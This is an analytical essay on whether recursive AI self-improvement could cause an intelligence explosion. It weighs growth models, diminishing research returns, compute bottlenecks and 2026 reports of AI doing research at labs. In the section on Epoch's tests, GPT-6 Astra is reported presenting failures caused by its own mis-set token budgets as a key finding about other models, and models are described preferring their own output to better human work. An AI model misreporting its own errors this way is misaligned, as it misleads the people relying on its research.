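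The chess record shows only how well programs play. People designed the programs, and a program rated 3400 was no better at designing programs than one rated 2400. The analogy also changes what x means. Felten's x is intelligence, but the quantity that grows exponentially in the chess data is compute and algorithmic efficiency. If x is more like an Elo rating and grows as t log t, a system's odds of beating its original version rise faster than exponentially.

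Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, describes a bleaker case that he calls an "intelligence fizzle". An AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gains log(w). It reinvests the gain and reaches log(w + log(w)), and the series soon converges. If w is a million, the first round yields 13.8 and all later rounds together add almost nothing. Felten's case uses the same logarithm, but the AI fizzles here because it invests only a single block of work, while Felten's system goes on working and keeps improving.

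### Naam's N² argument

In 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam used computational chemistry to make an argument about self-improving AI. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but chemistry is still hard to simulate because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N² for a problem of size N. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

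Naam's x is the ability to do AI research. The 70% seems to come from dividing the square root of 2, which is 1.41, by 2. But this calculation contradicts the example, in which a team of ability 1 has already built a machine of ability 2. If ability 1 is enough to reach 2, then under an N² rule ability 2 can reach 2.83, which is 41% better. The next three generations reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching a limit of 4.

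In a second post, Naam reported that a reader's spreadsheet showed this kind of convergence for almost any difficulty that rises faster than in proportion to intelligence. The limit of 4 in the example depends on giving each generation the same amount of time and having it start from scratch. Suppose instead that systems build on earlier designs, and that a system of ability x does x units of work per year:

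| Total work needed to reach ability x | Time for each doubling of x | Growth of x |
|---|---|---|
| x | same as the one before | exponential |
| x² | 2 times the one before | linear |
| x³ | 4 times the one before | square root of time |
| 2^x | rises ever faster | about the logarithm of time |

Naam is right that none of these runs away, but none levels off either. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same dividing line, where each doubling takes about twice as much work as the one before and doublings come at a steady pace. Finney's E² belongs in the last row, since doubling x there squares the work. That is a far more pessimistic assumption than Naam's N², under which a doubling only quadruples the work.

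### Diminishing returns to research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense as a quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. In the equation, f might rise steeply for a while, but an explosion requires it to keep doing so.

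Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find, much as the remaining fish in a pond become harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

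Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

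Thorstad's semiconductor figure doesn't settle the matter, however. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about 3-million-fold from 1971 to 2014. Research effort, and therefore the effort needed for each doubling, rose eighteenfold, but the effort needed for each additional transistor on a chip fell by a factor of about 165,000. The implications for self-improvement depend on how much researchers benefit from better chips.

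Ord describes economic models that make this dependence explicit. In these models, x is the computational efficiency of AI systems that can already do research as well as people. Doubling x lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. If C is the amount of hardware, the number of researchers is C × x, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = δ × C^λ × x^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help (less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model predicts runaway growth if λ is greater than β. It therefore already includes diminishing research productivity, which prevents runaway growth only if β is at least as large as λ.

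In the semiconductor example, β is about 0.19 if λ is 1. If every improvement in chips had increased research effort proportionally, the exponent would then be about 1.8, well above the threshold. If research effort had grown only with the logarithm of chip performance, growth would have stayed below the threshold. This illustration comes from another industry and is not an estimate for AI.

Thorstad's case therefore depends mostly on another of his reasons, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He notes that the transistor count of the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. His doubt seems right, but the economic models require only that 33 million times the hardware do far more research, which it could do by running more copies of an AI. Ord therefore says that this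 is really a model of a "labour explosion".

A thousand copies of an AI could achieve nearly a thousand times as much as one if they worked on separate problems and had enough computers for their experiments. If they all attempted the same problem, returns would soon shrink, as they do in best-of-N sampling.

### What complexity theory leaves open

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern writes out the objection as a chain of premises and disputes nearly all of them. The objection is that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It would gain only slightly more by solving them, which would make little difference in the long run.

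Gwern's best reply is that an agent seldom has to solve the worst case exactly, as satisfiability solvers and approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem show. An agent can also change the task, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows lines painted on the floor. Computational complexity also limits people as much as machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that dangerous robots would not need fast solutions to every problem in NP, only better imperfect heuristics than ours.

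These points refute the claim that complexity theory *proves* that machines can't far surpass people. They don't show that returns to self-improvement are high, since nobody has established what kind of problem designing an AI is. Felten calls this a question for computational complexity theory.

Gwern also argues that constant factors matter. Better code and specialised chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster, which might let it handle a problem several times larger. This argument works when running time grows polynomially with problem size. If it grows as N³, for example, a thousandfold speed-up allows a problem ten times the size. The argument is weak against combinatorial explosion, where the same speed-up adds only about ten steps to the search even with a branching factor of 2.

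The remaining reply about costs is that an AI's resources can grow, whereas Gwern thinks Naam assumes they stay fixed. A capable system could earn money and buy more computers. But if returns are logarithmic, its resources have to grow exponentially for its ability to grow linearly. That growth also depends on slower processes. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. If better software can't sustain acceleration alone, the three together still might, at a slower pace.

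### Brains and computing power

Brown (1999) replied to Finney by asking why humans seem so much smarter than apes if search is so hard. Brown said human brains are larger, but not by enough to make much difference under Finney's argument. Lorrey (1999) objected that people do have a lot more brain than other animals.

Yudkowsky compares the human brain with the chimpanzee's, which is about a quarter of the size. The path from our ape-like ancestors to modern humans took about five million years of improvements to the brain's "algorithms", but not a hundredfold increase in its size. He concludes that this counts against models in which every linear gain in thinking requires exponentially more hardware.

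This is good evidence against one version of the objection, but it does not refute logarithmic returns. Fourfold growth is two doublings, and each could have brought a large gain. At very small budgets, chess engines gained about 300 Elo points per doubling. Two such doublings would give odds of about 32 to 1, even though the gain per doubling shrinks at larger budgets. Two points also can't show the shape of a curve, especially when the algorithms changed between them. Yudkowsky says that most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic and that we can learn very little quantitatively from the comparison.

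He has a subtler argument that makes better use of the same facts. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would have favored the saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, a faster machine helped the newest SAT solvers far more than the oldest.

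However, evolution rewards offspring rather than intelligence. A slightly cleverer hominid might have outcompeted its neighbours, which would make even a small gain in thinking worth a large amount of energy. Some of the human advantage may also have come from a one-time change. Yudkowsky discusses speech and writing, which let knowledge build up across generations, so our collective achievements overstate what one brain can do. *Why AI may not foom* adds that hunter-gatherers, who have the same brains as we do, don't make toys a thousand times better than a chimpanzee's.

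Gwern reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise, that returns to neurons diminish. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to argue that it is 284 times smarter. A cat has about eleven times as many as a mouse and doesn't seem correspondingly better at catching mice. Yet humans, with 86 billion, have remade the planet. Yudkowsky sees no sign of diminishing returns, but both could be right, because he mostly compares intelligence with the evolutionary pressure that produced it, while Gwern compares it with the number of neurons. Neither comparison measures how much a better AI would add to AI research.

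### Searching deeper or changing the problem

Brown suggested two ways to become more intelligent. The easy way is to search deeper with faster hardware or better heuristics. This runs into Finney's problem, although even one or two extra plies can decide a chess game. The hard way is to reformulate the problem in simpler terms, so that the combinatorial explosion disappears. Humans may have done this by representing the world at a higher level than apes do.

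Reformulation can clearly make the search much smaller for some problems. Ignoring which ball is which reduced the sixteen-ball Gripper task from 10 million states to 96. But finding new descriptions seems to happen in irregular jumps, which a smooth f(x) describes badly. A system that got much better at finding such descriptions could escape logarithmic returns for a long time, but if few good ones remain, it would soon have to rely on deeper search again.

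The real world may also be harder to search than a board game because longer plans bring in new kinds of events. A chess position has about 35 moves however far ahead the program looks. But someone predicting a house price can mostly ignore a change of government or a new railway line over one year, and not over ten. Suppose there are two possibilities at the first step, three at the second, four at the third and so on. Ten steps then have about 40 million possible sequences, compared with 1,024 if there were always two possibilities. The eleventh step multiplies the number of sequences by twelve and the next by thirteen, so search depth grows more slowly than the logarithm of computing power.

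Measurement can prevent much of this combinatorial growth. If a test halfway through a project shows which first half worked, the system can run two short searches instead of one long one. It can also control some events instead of predicting them, or reuse a good strategy instead of searching again. But physical tests and construction take time, so these methods replace some of the computation with waiting and make each round of improvement longer.

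### Whether growth accelerates

Writers on the intelligence explosion often conflate three questions: whether growth accelerates, what level it finally reaches and how much a small lead matters. The growth equation mainly concerns the first. Accelerating growth is also different from fast growth. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing at a steady 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty, although growth is exponential in both cases.

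The equation also leaves out how long a round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose every round takes a year and adds x² to the ability x. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability is still finite after any number of years. Now suppose each round only doubles x, but the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years. A true runaway therefore depends on rounds that shorten towards zero.

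Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much this delay matters. In December 1942, each fission in the reactor caused an average of 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had caused 1.0006 fissions each time, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

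Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers could keep shortening each round of self-improvement without limit. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but training takes months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, then settle at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

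A few rounds of rapid progress wouldn't show whether a runaway will occur. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a runaway without strong assumptions about the form of f.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from one of intelligence and compares what participants and outside observers might experience. If all AI researchers were programs and ran ten times faster, people outside would see ten times the progress per year, but by their own clocks, the programs would progress at the same rate as before. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. But a fast AI researcher, unlike the dog, can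 use the extra time to look for better methods.

### How high it ends

How sharply or how long a self-improving system accelerates does not determine how far above human ability it ends up. In Naam's example with square-root returns, ability levels off at four times that of the entire team that built the first machine. He presents this as a case without "escape velocity", but such a machine would still be extraordinary. Gwern argues more generally that Good's argument never required endless growth; what matters is whether improvement stops above the human level.

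Thorstad addresses a stronger claim, that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. His arguments are strongest against that claim because the effects of diminishing returns accumulate over many rounds of improvement. He accepts that diminishing returns may not stop a process that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Naam says in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* that machines smarter than humans are possible in principle but much harder and further away than enthusiasts think.

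Ord lists several possible limits to self-improvement. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Long before reasoning became perfect, progress could stop at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

Reaching infinity on some scales is less impressive than it sounds. If x is the average time a system works before making a mistake, x becomes infinite once the system is perfectly reliable at the tasks in question, as a pocket calculator nearly is at arithmetic.

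### How much a small lead matters

Felten observes that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence, because turning computing power into things people value has sharply diminishing returns. Gwern answers that small advantages can have large effects, especially in competition. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a delivery company with a profit margin of only a few per cent gains a great deal by cutting its costs by 1% or 2%. These claims are compatible, since Felten is discussing benefits to everyone and Gwern is discussing advantages over a rival.

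In Gwern's chess example, an engine rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak has an expected score of about 94% per game, but would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. That lead is large, and a player with a 100-point lead would need a match of about 101 games to have the same 99.8% chance of winning it (ignoring draws, so that the expected score is the chance of winning a game). A modest advantage makes winning overall nearly certain if there are enough rounds, the rounds are independent and the loser doesn't learn from them, but a war or a race to patent a drug may have only one round.

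The value of a head start also depends on the growth equation. If two systems follow the same path one unit of time apart and f(x) = x^0.5, the leader's relative advantage in ability shrinks from 36% at time 5 to 21% at time 9. With exponential growth, the leader is always 2.7 times as able. With f(x) = x^1.1, it is about 6 times as able at time 5 and 1,024 times as able at time 9.

A lead can still matter without acceleration. Thorstad doubts an explosion partly because if nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Ord uses the same factor of ten to show why self-improvement could be dangerous even without an explosion, since it would compress a decade of ordinary progress into each year. A developer that reached that speed six months before its rivals would gain five years' worth of progress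 on them, less whatever they achieved in those six months.

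## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The growth equation predicts either runaway growth or a slowdown, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers can estimate this from decades of software improvements. AI companies have recently begun to provide more direct evidence by reporting how much of their research AI does.

### How much research each doubling takes

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers, running on a fixed amount of hardware. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much research.

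In Forethought's simplest example, progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (r of about 0.6), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (r of about 1.7), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The threshold is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

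If the researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 doublings in the first year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | the same | 12 doublings in the first year |
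| 1.4 | 0.82 times | runaway within 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | runaway within 3.4 months |

Even with r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the total yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025, including gains from more hardware. But the starting speed is very uncertain. Forethought expects that the computers used to train such a system could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed thousands of seconds of reasoning to match one second of an expert's thought, however, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

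### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought cites an analysis that found a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. The research group Epoch AI produced the other estimates in the table with a more careful statistical method.

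| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, and cites preliminary work by Epoch suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. It then raises its estimate by up to a factor of two to account for methods that add to the gains from better training, such as prompting, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Its best guess for r is 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgements, and the only interval calculated from data includes values below and above 1.

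The estimates have several weaknesses. Counting researchers does not account for changes in their quality. Epoch's figure for image recognition measures the computation needed to train a system, but the feedback loop also depends on the computation needed to run one. And r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. Suppose each doubling of research effort adds 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of the compute used for experiments adds 0.2. If compute doubled three times for every doubling of research effort, a study that ignored compute would find r = 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. If the compute for experiments were fixed, the true r would be 0.8, and progress would slow down.

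Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it does so in full proportion, each doubling of software doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, and r in this example is exactly 1. But researchers may have found many of their improvements because new hardware let them try methods that nobody could run before. With fixed hardware, those easy discoveries would run out. For these reasons, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2, so the historical data do not settle whether there would be a runaway.

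### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Fixed hardware would hold back progress less if more thinking could make up for fewer experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute K and researchers L into one measure of research effort:

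F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). In the table, compute stays fixed at 1, γ is ½, and the number of researchers increases.

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

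If σ is 0.5, even a million researchers can't double the research effort of one. Any σ below 1 caps research effort while compute is fixed, though the cap is higher when σ is closer to 1. Runaway software progress would then require each proportional improvement to make the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would eventually produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

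They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they used compute itself as the input, and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

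An invented example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a laboratory responds by using 400 times as much of it per researcher. The laboratory seems to substitute compute for people very readily, and σ is 2.6. But suppose its largest models also come to need 1,000 times as much compute to train. A full-sized experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher as before, and the laboratory runs 0.4 times as many of them per researcher. That fall is small compared with the rise in price, so σ is 0.2.

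Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company and year. The second estimate therefore measures a trade-off between researchers and experiments without any data on how many experiments there were. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

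They also point out that if the first specification were right, controlling for training compute should not have changed σ, but it did. This seems weaker evidence than it looks, because they had calculated research compute from training compute. Once the regression controls for training compute, it has little left to explain except the number of employees.

The disagreement is partly about how large experiments have to be. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers might also design better experiments, catch errors before running them and stop them early. But in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, a fixed thousandfold saving in compute does not change the conditions for a runaway. To avoid the compute bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments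 as models grew.

### What AI companies report

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the programming at the leading laboratories. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that the other 12% needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and that AI made 80% to 90% of code changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

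Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speedup in the AI research process as a whole. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If programming takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only 1.4 times as fast. The remaining time may go to waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next. Any speedup could also be too recent to show in the index. If research had been 20% faster for five months, the index would be only one month ahead of its old trend.

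One of the few specific contributions with a published measurement is also small. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose improvements cut the training time of language models by 1%. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and at that rate a 1% saving equals less than three days of progress. A laboratory could make many such improvements, though.

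In November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, but Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying the process runs on its own.

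This does not necessarily contradict the October report. AI could be contributing a great deal while progress stays on its old trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Google could also release four models in five weeks, as it did that autumn, without improving its models faster. But the October finding is better evidence about speed, because Kavukcuoglu was describing a cause and the coverage of his interview includes no measurement of its effect.

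Statements from two other companies are similarly hard to turn into a rate, because neither includes a figure for how much faster research has become. ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said progress had sped up noticeably since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors. The newsletter Latent Space reports that one of OpenAI's leaders called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted.

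Tasks that only humans can do may limit how much AI speeds up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. More efficient AI does more research with the same compute, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In this model, running many more copies of a system that can't choose good research questions would soon stop helping. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which is the limit Whitfill and Wu studied.

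### Tests on research tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its employees do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the standards that a human employee would have to meet, but their output on every task would have needed revision or been rejected.

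The failures often came from poor judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. A research system that makes such mistakes can run many more experiments and still draw the wrong conclusions.

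*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November test met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

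These weaknesses limit what extra compute can do. A model that relies on its first attempt hardly searches at all, and one that prefers its own work is biased against alternatives. It could easily generate 100 research plans, but it might not choose the best one. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check each proof, but no program can check whether a research question is worth asking.

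The test probably understates how much models can do, because tasks they master can drop out of the score. Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch studies trends in AI, so its work differs from the programming and model training that a laboratory would most want to automate. Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on practical programming and described it as one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers.

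### The growing supply of chips

Logarithmic returns can still bring steady progress if compute grows exponentially, as it did in computer chess. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

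The table uses the long-run chess figure of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute to show how the pace depends on growth in chips. It only illustrates the arithmetic, because AI research may not have the same returns to compute as chess.

| Growth in compute | Elo points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 188 |
| Doubling every 9 months | 97 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 49 |
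| Flat chip sales, first year | 63 |
| Flat chip sales, fifth year | 18 |

If chip sales stopped growing, companies would still add the same number of chips every quarter, but each addition would be a smaller share of what they already had. When sales have doubled every nine months for a long time, all the chips ever sold amount to nearly five quarters of current sales. With flat sales from then on, the total would take about 14 months to double. The next doubling would take 29 months, and the one after that almost five years. Growth would slow further as old chips wore out.

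Such a slowdown would also make the feedback loop easier to detect. While compute grows exponentially, a steady rise in ability could come from compute alone. If compute growth slowed and ability kept rising at the same rate, something else would have to be contributing more, possibly AI's own research. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth might already provide a test, but worldwide chip sales don't measure how much compute any one laboratory had.

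Slower chip growth could also slow software improvement. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, extra AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments, and the laboratories would lose both sources of progress. If their first estimate is right, AI researchers could replace many of those experiments, and software could keep improving after the supply of chips levelled off.
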